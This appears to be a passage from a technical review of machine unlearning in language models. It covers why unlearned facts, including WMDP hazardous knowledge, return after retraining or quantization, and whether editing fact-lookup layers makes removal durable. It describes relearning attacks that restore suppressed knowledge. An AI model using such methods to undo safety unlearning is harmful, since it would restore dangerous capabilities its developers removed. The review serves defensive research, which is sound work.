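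Gradient ascent and NPO use a loss that depends only on the model's output, so training changes whichever weights lower that loss fastest. RMU acts at a particular layer, but it is meant to disrupt the computation there whether or not that layer stores the facts. None of the three involves locating the weights that hold the content, unlike methods that confine unlearning to layers chosen for what they store.

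### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to make Llama 3 8B unlearn facts from its original training. The facts covered the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge, and hazardous knowledge from the WMDP benchmark. They divided each set into five groups of 157 questions, retrained the unlearned model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Among models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set, recovery was at least 88% for every method.

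This tests storage because the facts are independent, so learning the year of one treaty does not reveal the year of an unrelated earthquake. Weak unlearning does not explain the result. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining restored much of the accuracy on the years.

They also ran an experiment in which they knew which layers held the facts and which suppressed them. They froze the upper half of the layers and taught the model random birthdays until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze the lower half instead and used gradient difference to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them could not change. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

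Recovery was much lower for the birthdays that Deeb and Roger planted without restricting which layers could change. Perhaps gradient difference removes planted facts only when it can change the layers that hold them, and otherwise just hides them. The two experiments also used different retain sets and settings, so the layers may not explain the whole difference. A direct test would vary only which half of the network the unlearning could change.

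*Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that the format of the retraining data can matter more than the topic, which an earlier benchmark had identified as the main factor. Texts about the same people in a different format did not restore the forgotten answers, while texts about other people in the same format did. A relearning test can therefore miss surviving knowledge if the format of its retraining data differs too much from that of the test questions.

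*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) compares each unlearned network with a stricter baseline, a network retrained without the forgotten facts. The networks are knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as links between entities. Both receive the same further training, which contains none of the forgotten facts. Leakage is how much better the unlearned network then does on those facts than the retrained one. Newer unlearning methods have brought recovery far below 88% in Deeb and Roger's test, so that figure applies only to the methods of 2024.

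### Match strengths in the final layers

One explanation comes from the restoration experiments by Hong and colleagues, in which the original match strengths brought back far more than the original value vectors. They had used gradient difference and a preference-based method to remove ten well-known concepts, such as a famous book series, from each model. Their score was

recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

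where the error is the mean squared difference from the original model's output scores. Restoring only the attention outputs in the middle or upper layers brought recovery above 0.3, and restoring attention and match strengths together brought it above 0.9.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the apparent forgetting comes mainly from the final layers' match strengths, probably because fine-tuning can adjust these faster than stored knowledge. But they restored the value vectors by copying weights from the original model, and the match strengths by copying activations. A copied activation reflects everything the original model computed in earlier layers. If unlearning had damaged only layer 12 of a 32-layer model, copying the original match strengths into layer 31 could still bring the answer back, because the original model computed them with an intact layer 12. Like causal tracing, the experiment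 identifies a point the answer passes through, but the weights that unlearning changed may be in earlier layers.

The failure of restored value vectors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a value vector adds nothing to the output while its match strength is zero. Restoring it would not help even if unlearning had altered it. The recovery of 0.9 is more convincing because the researchers obtained it with the unlearned model's own value vectors. At least in the restored layers, these vectors still worked almost as well as the originals.

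Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, examined the weights. They projected value vectors onto the model's vocabulary to see which tokens each one promotes, and looked for vectors whose tokens clearly belong to one concept. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, covers hundreds of concepts in two language models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors. When they damaged the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge, and prompts designed to get around the unlearning became less effective.

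This is some of the best evidence that the location of a change matters, because changing the located weights directly achieved what training on outputs had not. It applies most clearly to concepts that have their own recognizable vector, which may be easier to remove than facts spread over many rows and layers. Knowledge that clever prompts can't recover may still return after retraining.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show theoretically in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that a small change near the output can greatly alter the tokens a model predicts, so that it appears to have forgotten a great deal, while leaving the features computed by the lower layers intact. This explains how final-layer suppression could work, but it does not establish that fine-tuning always works this way.

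### A shared inhibitor

Retraining a network on some unlearned facts might restore others because one mechanism suppresses them all. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that unlearning adds an inhibitor, a mechanism that blocks certain answers in certain contexts. If the same inhibitor covers the whole forget set (the facts to be unlearned), retraining on any part of that set removes the block on the rest.

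To test this, they tried to make a model develop several inhibitors. Their method divides the forget set into groups, say A and B. It first unlearns A while training the model to keep B, which requires a mechanism that affects A alone. It then unlearns both. Later retraining on B should remove whatever suppresses B but leave the mechanism specific to A.

They first tried this with a simple classifier that labels points on a plane. Both versions of unlearning reduced accuracy on A and B to 2% or less. Retraining on one group then had these effects on the other:

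| Unlearning | Retrained on A: accuracy on B | Retrained on B: accuracy on A |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 93% | 93% |
| In layers | 96% | 30% |

The protection worked in only one direction. Group A, unlearned first, stayed mostly hidden after retraining on group B, but B returned completely after retraining on A. This is the expected result if the second stage created an inhibitor shared by both groups.

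In a one-layer transformer, layered unlearning gave protection in both directions. Retraining on B raised accuracy on A from 33% to 76% after ordinary unlearning, but only from 34% to 51% after layered unlearning. Swapping components between the networks showed that this resistance depended on attention. The network had no MLPs, so the experiment could not have found an inhibitor in MLPs.

Results for Zephyr-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, resembled those for the classifier. With three groups and a layered version of RMU, retraining on B restored C but not A. A layered version of an NPO-type method protected less well. Retraining on running text instead of multiple-choice questions also removed some of the protection. It raised accuracy on the held-out questions by about 5% on average for ordinary RMU, and by about 10% for the layered version when the researchers retrained on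 later groups and tested earlier ones.

Qian and colleagues did not directly observe an inhibitor in the language model, but their account correctly predicted that the order of unlearning would matter. It also implies that lower recovery doesn't necessarily mean the model stores less, since the model would still hold group A behind a separate block. Deeb and Roger had warned that their test could miss facts hidden in separate places, and layered unlearning deliberately moves a model towards that situation.

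### Fast suppression and slow drift

Knowledge may also return because training stopped before erasing it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long old content lasts as fine-tuning continues. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar because they needed content whose structure was fully known.

Every string in this grammar starts as a single symbol. Rules replace that symbol with a pair of symbols, then replace each of those with another pair, and so on through four levels, producing 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each level had 24 symbols, and each symbol could be replaced by any of six interchangeable pairs. No two symbols shared a pair, so every string had only one possible structure.

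After a million steps of training on the full grammar, the researchers deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and fine-tuned the network on strings made with the other three. They did not penalize the deleted pairs, but only left them out. They then tracked how often the network wrote deleted pairs, and whether it still internally represented a deleted pair in its input the same way as a kept synonym. The two measures could differ, just as a person who moves to a new region may soon stop using a dialect word but understand it for decades.

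The share of deleted rules in the network's output fell from 50% to nearly zero at every level of the grammar, but the representations of deleted and kept synonyms stayed almost identical for orders of magnitude more training steps before they began to separate. Until then, the network could still use deleted pairs in the context to predict what came next.

The effect of the learning rate η suggests that the two changes have different causes. With Adam, the optimizer in this experiment, each step moves a weight by roughly η regardless of the size of the gradient. If successive steps have the same direction, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions vary at random, they partly cancel, and the typical distance is η√t. The time needed to move a distance d is therefore

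steady pull: t = d/η

random noise: t = (d/η)²

Luo and colleagues compared three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. The time taken to suppress the old outputs scaled as 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time taken to lose the representations scaled as 1/η². This would be expected if training steadily pushes the old outputs down, while random differences between batches of training text slowly wear away the representations. For example, at a learning rate of 0.0001, a steady pull takes 100 steps to cover a distance of 0.01, and random noise takes 10,000. Tripling the learning rate reduces these times to about 33 and 1,111 steps.

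They tested this explanation by removing tokens from the loss once the network gave them a low enough probability. This stopped the steady push against deleted rules, but the representations decayed at the same pace as before.

In another experiment, the researchers retrained the network on the full grammar from different points in the fine-tuning and counted the steps until deleted rules again made up 45% of its output. If they started after suppression but before the representations had decayed, the network relearned rules at the upper three levels of the grammar faster than a new network learned them. If they started at the latest point, it relearned only top-level rules faster. The fine-tuned network always took longer than a new one to learn bottom-level rules, because these rules are easy to learn from scratch and the fine-tuned network first had to undo the suppression.

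Relearning also slowed before the representations began to decay. Slow relearning can therefore reflect stronger suppression of content that is still there. Luo and colleagues report this test for a single run, so the exact times are less reliable than the general pattern.

They found similar timescales in an eight-layer transformer trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after step 100. French returned immediately if retraining began before the deterioration, and much less readily if it began afterwards. English and Turkish gave similar results. In two language models for writing code, they saw this delay between the loss of output and the deterioration of representations only in limited cases.

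All these experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on narrower data. Unlearning methods are designed to suppress the old content, so their timescales may differ. The account is compatible with both earlier explanations, because an early change in match strengths or a new inhibitor could suppress outputs while the representations survive. The account does not depend on any particular layer. One of the probes tested every layer and used the best result, so it would detect content surviving anywhere in the network but could not show where decay began.

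### Distance from the original weights

Luo and colleagues also varied how far the weights could drift from their original values. When they continually pulled the weights back towards those values, the network suppressed the deleted rules just as quickly, but a strong enough pull preserved the rules' representations for the whole run. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and so away from their original values, could make the representations disappear sooner. Networks that behaved the same way therefore retained different amounts of the old representations, depending on how far their weights had moved.

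Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found a related pattern across unlearning methods, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. In the main experiment, they tried to make a network forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class in CIFAR-10. Typical pictures would not have tested forgetting, because a network recognizes them as aeroplanes even if it has never seen them.

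A network retrained without the 500 pictures classified just under half of them correctly, and networks treated with several unlearning methods scored close to that. The researchers then trained both kinds of network further on the retained pictures alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100% in the networks treated with the weaker methods, but hardly changed in the network retrained from scratch. Training on the retained pictures could not have taught the networks to classify the forgotten ones, so the unlearned networks must have kept information about them. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers used new pictures instead of the retained ones, which suggests that returning to the original training data matters too.

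Siddiqui and colleagues compared two measures of the change in the weights. One is the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned networks:

distance = ‖θ_unlearned − θ_original‖

The other tests the networks in between, whose weights are

θ(a) = (1 − a) θ_original + a θ_unlearned, for a between 0 and 1

The two networks are linearly connected if accuracy stays high all the way from a = 0 to a = 1, and separated by a barrier if it collapses on the way. The unlearning methods with the greatest recovery had moved the weights only a short distance. The method in this group that was examined most closely also left the unlearned network linearly connected to the original, whereas a barrier separated the original from the network retrained from scratch.

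The researchers used this finding to design methods that deliberately move the weights. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retained pictures. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted recovery much better than earlier methods. A third method created a large barrier but moved the weights only a short distance, and it resisted recovery less well, so distance was the better predictor of resistance.

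The weights can move far without changing old outputs, as in the frozen-feature example, if they move only in directions that the old examples do not use. Random noise moves them in all directions, including the ones those examples use. Accuracy on new pictures also fell, and it fell most with the most resistant methods, so some of their resistance may reflect general damage.

The same problem appears in language models. Xu and colleagues gave Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, 100 unlearning requests in a row and then retrained it. Before unlearning, the model predicted 78.9% of tokens correctly on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

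| Method | Learning rate during unlearning | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after retraining | Retain set after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| NPO | 0.000003 | 78.3% | 81.2% | 65.4% |
| NPO | 0.000005 | 51.0% | 82.7% | 65.5% |
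| NPO | 0.00003 | 37.8% | 57.0% | 45.6% |

Only the highest learning rate prevented full recovery, and it also permanently harmed performance on the retain set. Gradient ascent at that rate left the model hardly able to predict anything, so the erasure was poorly targeted. When accuracy on the forget set ended above its original level, retraining had probably taught the model the texts again as well as recovering knowledge that remained.

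If unlearning moves a network's weights only a short distance, further training may easily reverse the change. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes networks that had learned logical clauses, one of which the researchers then erased. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses sometimes restored it. Random drift alone is an unlikely explanation, even if the erased network was still close to the original, because the weights consistently moved along the line of the original erasure.

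*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for this recovery. Training on related text can restore deleted content that the text doesn't contain, if the training raises the probability of answers with that content more than that of answers without it. This effect resembles the overlap between examples that causes forgetting, but here the overlap restores the content. The theory covers only content added by fine-tuning, so it may not apply to facts from a model's original training.

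Other protections may also work less well when unlearning can change only a small part of the network. Sharpness-aware training, for example, looks for weights around which small changes make little difference. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), adding it to RMU changed accuracy after relearning by only about one point across 18 concepts. The paper's explanation is that this training helps more when unlearning can change more weights, whereas RMU changes only a narrow block of neighbouring layers. If so, the number of layers changed may matter as well as their depth.

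### Common and rare directions

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the direction of the change instead of its total size. They recorded the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. A few directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

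For each direction v, they measured how far retraining reversed the effect of unlearning:

recovery along v = [(h_unlearned − h_retrained) · v] / [(h_unlearned − h_original) · v]

Each h is a representation from the model at the named stage, and a value of 1 means complete reversal. Gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along minor directions.

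A simplified analysis, in which the network responds almost linearly to small weight changes, gives the approximate formula

recovery along v ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along v, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cT is 0.03, a direction with variance 100 recovers by 95% and one with variance 1 by only 3%. Many examples share the dominant directions, so retraining on some facts also changes the activations for others. Minor directions are more specific to individual examples.

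Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, which concentrates the change in the minor ones. They combined this with RMU and with MLP breaking, which makes MLP outputs differ in direction from the originals. They also tested it alongside CIR, an existing technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients. The table gives results for the cybersecurity part of WMDP under Deeb and Roger's test, and accuracy on a general knowledge test, which checks for wider damage.

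| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU, minor directions | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU with CIR, minor directions | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking with CIR, minor directions | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

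The best combination kept accuracy after retraining within seven points of guessing. On the biology part of WMDP, accuracy was 26.4%, compared with 64.0% for the original model. The combination did almost no damage to general knowledge, so the low accuracy is unlikely to come from an inability to learn. But targeting minor directions on its own improved RMU by less than a point, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement in MLP breaking.

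To check that the choice of directions mattered, Xiao and colleagues compared versions of the same method with 32 dominant, 32 intermediate or 32 random directions removed. Accuracy after retraining was 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6% respectively. They emphasize the increase during retraining, which was 5.7 points for dominant directions and over 17 for the others. That comparison exaggerates the advantage of removing dominant directions, because the other two versions started at about 20% and part of their increase only brought them back to the 25% expected from guessing. The difference of five or six points in final accuracy is a fairer estimate, though it would be close to the margin of error with test groups as small as Deeb and Roger's.

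The low scores also have two possible explanations. The facts may be gone, or each one may still be stored in directions shared with few other facts, so that retraining on some facts does not restore the rest.

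## Unlearning aimed at the layers that look up facts

Guo and colleagues restricted unlearning to the layers that supply a fact, to avoid merely suppressing it, and compared the result with training other weights. They make the strongest case that a layer's function predicts how durable unlearning in that layer will be.

### From a name to an answer

Earlier researchers had worked out how Pythia 2.8B, a smaller language model, completes "LeBron James plays the sport of". The name covers several tokens, and the lowest layers combine them at its last token. The lookup layers then add a vector representing basketball at that position. The extraction components carry this information to the end of the prompt and turn it into the word "basketball".

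A multiple-choice question about the same athlete needs a letter instead of a word, so the model may use other extraction components to read the same stored sport. A simplified model with one number per athlete shows why this matters. Let sᵢ be +1 if athlete i plays basketball and −1 if the sport is baseball, and let

preference for basketball, answering in words = w × sᵢ

preference for basketball, answering with a letter = u × sᵢ

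where w and u stand for the two sets of extraction components and both start at 1. Setting w to zero removes every answer in words but leaves the multiple-choice answers intact. Retraining on a single athlete can also bring w back to 1, which restores the answers for all the others. If unlearning instead sets each sᵢ to zero, both formats fail, and retraining s₁ restores only the first athlete.

Low recovery in the second case still would not prove erasure, because another layer might hide each athlete's sport separately by adding −sᵢ.

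### Finding the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their main dataset matches 1,567 athletes to their sport, which is basketball, baseball or American football. They trained probes to read the correct sport at each layer and targeted the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2 to 7 of 28 in Gemma-7B, 2 to 8 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and 2 to 8 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. Some attention heads above layer 2 also affected how the models represented the sport, but the researchers left them out because they could have other roles.

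Probes of this kind need a few fixed categories, so they did not suit the second dataset, CounterFact, whose facts have many different answers. For CounterFact, the researchers used path patching, which corrupts only what one component sends to another and measures how much the correct answer's lead over a wrong one changes. They first found the components with a large direct effect on the output, which they took to be the extraction components. They then treated the MLPs that affected the answer through those components as the lookup layers.

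They compared these layers with weights chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching (a faster approximation of causal tracing), and at random. Each selection had the same number of trainable weights. Two other baselines had more, because one trained every MLP and the other trained the whole model.

### Removal that carries over to another format

In one experiment, researchers tried to make a model forget every basketball player's sport while keeping the other athletes' sports. They then asked the model which sport each basketball player played, both in the original format and as a multiple-choice question with four sports. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

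| Weights trained | Original format | Multiple choice | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random selection | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The fairest comparison is between unlearning in the parts of the model chosen by attribution patching and unlearning in the lookup layers. Both removed the answers almost completely in the original format, but only unlearning in the lookup layers carried over to multiple choice. Unlearning in randomly selected parts removed hardly anything even in the original format, so its high multiple-choice score is uninformative.

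Training the whole model also brought multiple-choice accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. The lower score for the lookup layers may therefore mean that the model avoids "basketball" more strongly, not that it holds less information.

Editing the lookup layers had a clearer advantage when the researchers replaced facts instead of deleting them. They assigned 16 or 64 athletes one of the two wrong sports, and whichever parts of the model they edited, it gave the new answers almost perfectly in the original format. In multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than any others, by over 40 percentage points. Editing these layers also worked best on multiple-choice questions about facts from CounterFact.

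### Retraining on half of the athletes

For the relearning test, Guo and colleagues split the edited athletes into two halves. They retrained each model on the true sports of one half for 20 steps, using LoRA in all layers, and tested it on the other half. Models edited at the locations identified by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the lost information, while those edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20%.

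The edits had worked almost equally well in the original format, so a difference in initial removal does not explain the gap. Larger training steps in the lookup layers do not explain it either. For the edits to 64 athletes, causal tracing used the same learning rate as the lookup layers in Gemma-7B, a rate five times as high in Gemma-2-9B, and a rate twice as high in Llama-3-8B.

The other baselines, which edited random weights, random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model, were all "competitive" with the lookup layers, although the lookup layers still did best. The random selections were competitive even though the researchers did not tune learning rates for them, but reused the rates chosen for causal tracing and the lookup layers. The test therefore shows that the layers identified by causal tracing were a poor place to edit, but it gives much less reason to think that the lookup layers are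 a uniquely good one.

The two recovery figures should also be compared with chance. With three sports, a model that knows nothing about an athlete should guess correctly about a third of the time. If the 20% is accuracy on the athletes left out of retraining, it is below chance, which suggests that the model was still giving the false sports it had learned. Lasting false answers are useful for editing, but they can hide the original fact without removing it. Giving the same false sports and the same retraining to a control model that never learned the real ones would help to show how much of the original knowledge survived.

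The relearning test was uninformative on the other tasks. When the researchers relabeled every athlete in one sport as a golfer, every model regained full accuracy, because retraining on half the basketball players taught it to answer "basketball" for the rest. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, so the test could hardly distinguish the locations. The contrast between 63% and 20% therefore comes from one kind of fact with three possible answers.

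### Why causal tracing did worse

Guo and colleagues think that causal tracing favours extraction components because these affect the answer most directly. Retraining then has to repair only the extraction, since the lookup layers still supply the sport. Their probe results support this explanation. Probes could read the true sport almost perfectly in some lower layers after edits guided by causal tracing, but much less well after edits to the lookup layers.

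Part of this result is guaranteed because information passes from lower layers to higher ones, so a probe below the edited layers must give the same result as before. The probes show that the lower layers still represent the sport, but they don't show that this is why retraining worked. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe results also differed little between editing the lookup layers and editing random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model.

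Another experiment fits the explanation less well. The researchers made models lose CounterFact facts by setting about 6 million weights to zero, then counted how many of those weights were in each part of the model.

| Weights available | Extraction heads set to zero | Extraction MLPs set to zero | Lookup MLPs set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.60% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Causal tracing | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.13% |
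| All MLPs | 0.00% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| Whole model | 1.30% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

With causal tracing, the changes were spread almost evenly between extraction and lookup. The whole-model version changed the extraction heads over ten times as much, yet whole-model training was competitive in the relearning test on athletes. If changing extraction components were enough to make an edit fragile, whole-model training should have done badly. These results leave the explanation incomplete but do not refute it, because the two experiments used different facts and different ways of changing weights.

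### Layers whose MLPs affect the answer most

Causal tracing can also identify lower layers, depending on the model and how researchers use it. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of MLPs and attention separately, averaging over all the tokens in 1,000 factual statements. In Zephyr-7B, MLPs had their largest effects in the lower layers, and attention had its largest further up. MLPs showed a similar pattern on questions about Harry Potter and news articles.

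The method, KUDA, takes the ten layers with the largest MLP effects and picks four neighbouring layers around the middle of that group or above it. In Zephyr-7B, it chose layers 6 to 9. It then trains only the matrices that hold the value vectors, to change the direction of the forget set's internal representation. To limit the damage, it removes the parts of each weight change that would strongly affect the retain set.

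On the hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP, KUDA reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.8% to 29.9% in biology and from 43.8% to 26.8% in cybersecurity, while its general-knowledge score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU did about as well on this model, but KUDA did clearly better on Qwen3-8B, where the general-knowledge score was 68.9% after KUDA and 60.0% after RMU.

Fang and colleagues also tried training other groups of layers. Training layers 12 to 15 or 21 to 24 failed to remove the knowledge effectively, while several choices between layers 4 and 9 worked well. This supports choosing layers with large MLP effects, but a large causal effect was not enough to make a layer a good target. Layers 3 to 6 had the largest effects, yet training them removed little of the target knowledge and badly damaged the model. Some layers from 10 to 12 also had large effects, and training those harmed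 general ability too.

The results depended on which component was trained as well as which layer. When the researchers also trained one attention matrix in each chosen layer, Zephyr-7B's general knowledge score fell to 33.1%, and its biology accuracy was 41.4%, compared with 29.9% without this extra training. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the extra training removed slightly more hazardous knowledge but again damaged general knowledge much more.

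These experiments compare the immediate effects of unlearning in different layers, and the amounts of removal and damage vary with the layers chosen. Fang and colleagues did not compare the layer choices at equal levels of removal or retrain the models to recover the knowledge. They did test KUDA against a prompt attack, a method for detecting which texts a model has trained on, and quantization, which stores weights less precisely. The model mostly withstood these tests, but they do not show whether unlearning in layers 6 to 9 resists retraining better than unlearning in other layers.

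### Layers with large gradients

Other researchers choose layers by how strongly the forget set's loss responds to a change in their weights. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, calculate

knowledge density of layer l = average of ‖g_l‖₁ over the forget set

where g_l is the gradient for that layer and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of its entries. They interpret a large value as a sign that the layer holds much of the knowledge.

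The researchers' own results give a reason to doubt this interpretation. Density rose sharply in the last two layers, but they report, without giving figures, that training only those layers led to poor unlearning. They attribute the high density to the layers' role in producing the output and exclude them from selection.

The method, KUnBR, first applies gradient difference to the whole model. It then puts a block of neighbouring layers from the unlearned model into the original one and unlearns again with all the other layers frozen. It repeats this for each selected block and returns the blocks to the unlearned model. The original model still gives the right answers, so training continues to change the block. In an already unlearned model, other layers might suppress the answers, and training might then change the block very little.

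On the dates of twentieth-century events, gradient difference and KUnBR both reduced the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 63.2% to 25.9%. After retraining on some of the facts, accuracy on the others was 68.3% with gradient difference and 36.0% with KUnBR. Because both methods had lowered accuracy equally before retraining, this result favours KUnBR's second round of unlearning. For random birthdays in Zephyr-7B, however, the two methods ended almost level, at 46.5% and 47.1%.

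It is less certain that the two methods also did equal damage to the model, because KUnBR's four general-ability scores after unlearning the dates match RMU's to the last digit, which may be a copying error.

KUnBR's success is also weak evidence about particular layers. By default it divides the model into eight blocks, excludes the last and selects six of the other seven. Guo, Wen and colleagues compared their selection with blocks near the input, blocks near the output and an even selection, and theirs reduced accuracy on the forget set most. But they did not match the selections for how much each removed, or run the relearning test on them.

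Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, add the retain set to the calculation:

score of layer l = ‖forget-set gradient‖ / (‖retain-set gradient‖ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means that changing the layer should affect the forget set much more than the retain set. Their method, FOM-UL, begins with a few high-scoring layers and adds more until the model has forgotten enough.

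They expected changes concentrated in a few layers to survive quantization better. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. If these values are 0.1 apart, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.52 to 0.54 still rounds to 0.5, so the change is lost. A larger change, from 0.52 to 0.58, survives because the weight now rounds to 0.6.

The table shows how much of the forget set Llama-3.2-1B still reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 10. The original model scored 5.80. SURE, used here with NPO, is an earlier method designed with quantization in mind. LUNAR redirects a model's internal activations.

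| Method | Full precision | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOM-UL | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 |
| SURE with NPO | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| LUNAR | 1.28 | 3.14 | 3.88 |

FOM-UL and LUNAR started almost equal, but FOM-UL regained less than half as much of the forgotten knowledge as LUNAR when quantized to 4 bits. But SURE regained the least and finished level with FOM-UL. The methods differ in more than the layers they target, so these figures do not isolate the effect of layer choice.

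Ranjan and colleagues also report a better balance between forgetting and general ability when unlearning targets high-scoring layers than when it targets only the lowest layers or too many layers. However, the comparison did not hold the amount of knowledge removed equal, and they tested recovery with quantization and adversarial prompts instead of retraining. Quantization can undo small weight changes, but it involves no training that could repair an extraction component.

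### How many layers to change

If knowledge is spread through a network, a narrow change might leave enough of it untouched for later training to bring it back. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, make this argument against methods that always edit the same few layers or a small set of weights. Their method, FIT, handles a long series of deletion requests and chooses new layers for each one. It removes one layer at a time and measures

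score of layer l = |loss without layer l − original loss|

It then trains the attention and MLP weights in the highest-scoring quarter of the layers (eight in Llama-3-8B). Like causal tracing, the score measures how much the output depends on a layer, so the method may select extraction components as well as lookup layers.

After 300 requests, FIT scored 0.73 on a measure of how closely its answers about the forget set matched those of a model never trained on that set, where 1 is a perfect match. Without layer selection, it scored 0.40 and lost more general ability, so concentrating the changes helped. PISCES, a narrower method, scored zero, but this gives little support to the argument about leftover knowledge. Its general knowledge score had also fallen to 25.6%, close to guessing, so damage to the model explains the zero whether or not any of the knowledge was left.

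Xu, Du and colleagues retrained the unlearned models on retained data, unrelated data or a mixture of both, and FIT was among the most resistant methods. They left out the forget set because they thought an attacker was unlikely to have it. This makes their test easier to pass than Deeb and Roger's, which retrains the model on some of the removed facts. The retraining test compared whole methods, so it did not show how recovery depends on the number or choice of layers. When they compared different proportions of layers, they measured only forgetting and general ability, and they did not equalize how much was removed.

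More direct evidence comes from KUnBR. Guo, Wen and colleagues varied the size and number of its blocks when unlearning the dates of events, and each time retrained the model on some of the facts. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining. The three columns correspond to 8, 16 and 24 selected layers in a 32-layer model.

| Blocks in the model | A quarter selected | Half selected | Three quarters selected |
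|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.1% → 25.9% | 23.4% → 45.6% | 23.4% → 25.9% |
| 8 | 23.4% → 44.9% | 20.9% → 30.4% | 24.1% → 31.6% |
| 16 | 25.0% → 24.7% | 30.4% → 50.0% | 38.6% → 15.2% |
| 32 | 25.0% → 23.4% | 34.8% → 50.0% | 53.8% → 29.1% |

In three of the four rows, selecting half of the layers led to higher accuracy after retraining than selecting a quarter. If narrow changes left more to recover, accuracy should have fallen as more layers were selected. The first column is the most informative because initial removal was nearly equal across its runs. Those runs all selected the same number of layers, yet their accuracy after retraining ranged from 23.4% to 44.9%.

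That range may come from the particular layers changed or from variation between training runs. It may also reflect general damage to the models, since two in the last column became much less accurate when retrained on facts of the same kind. Guo, Wen and colleagues do not report general ability for these settings. The table therefore cannot show which layers are best, but it is evidence against a simple rule that changing more layers makes unlearning more durable.

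### Lookup function compared with depth

The lookup layers that Guo and colleagues found for athletes lie in roughly the lowest quarter of their models. A rule such as "train the MLPs in the lowest quarter" would have selected nearly the same weights without any analysis of function. Fang and colleagues' results don't separate the effect of function from the effect of depth either. Their best layers lie slightly higher, and moving the selection down by only three layers, still within the region where MLPs have large effects, made unlearning fail.

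The random MLPs are the best available check, because they were not confined to one depth or one function. Edits to them carried over to multiple-choice questions much worse than edits to lookup layers did, so knowing a layer's function helps predict whether an edit will work in another format. But edits to the random MLPs were competitive in the relearning test, so neither function nor depth helps much in predicting durability.

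To separate the effect of lookup from the effect of depth, researchers would need facts that the same model looks up at different depths. They could unlearn each fact in its own lookup layers and, in separate runs, in the lookup layers of the other facts. They would stop each run at the same level of removal and damage, then retrain the model. For now, lookup layers are a better guide than causal tracing to where an edit should go, but until someone runs such a test, there is no good evidence that they predict resistance to retraining better than depth does.

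## Experiments that plant knowledge in known weights

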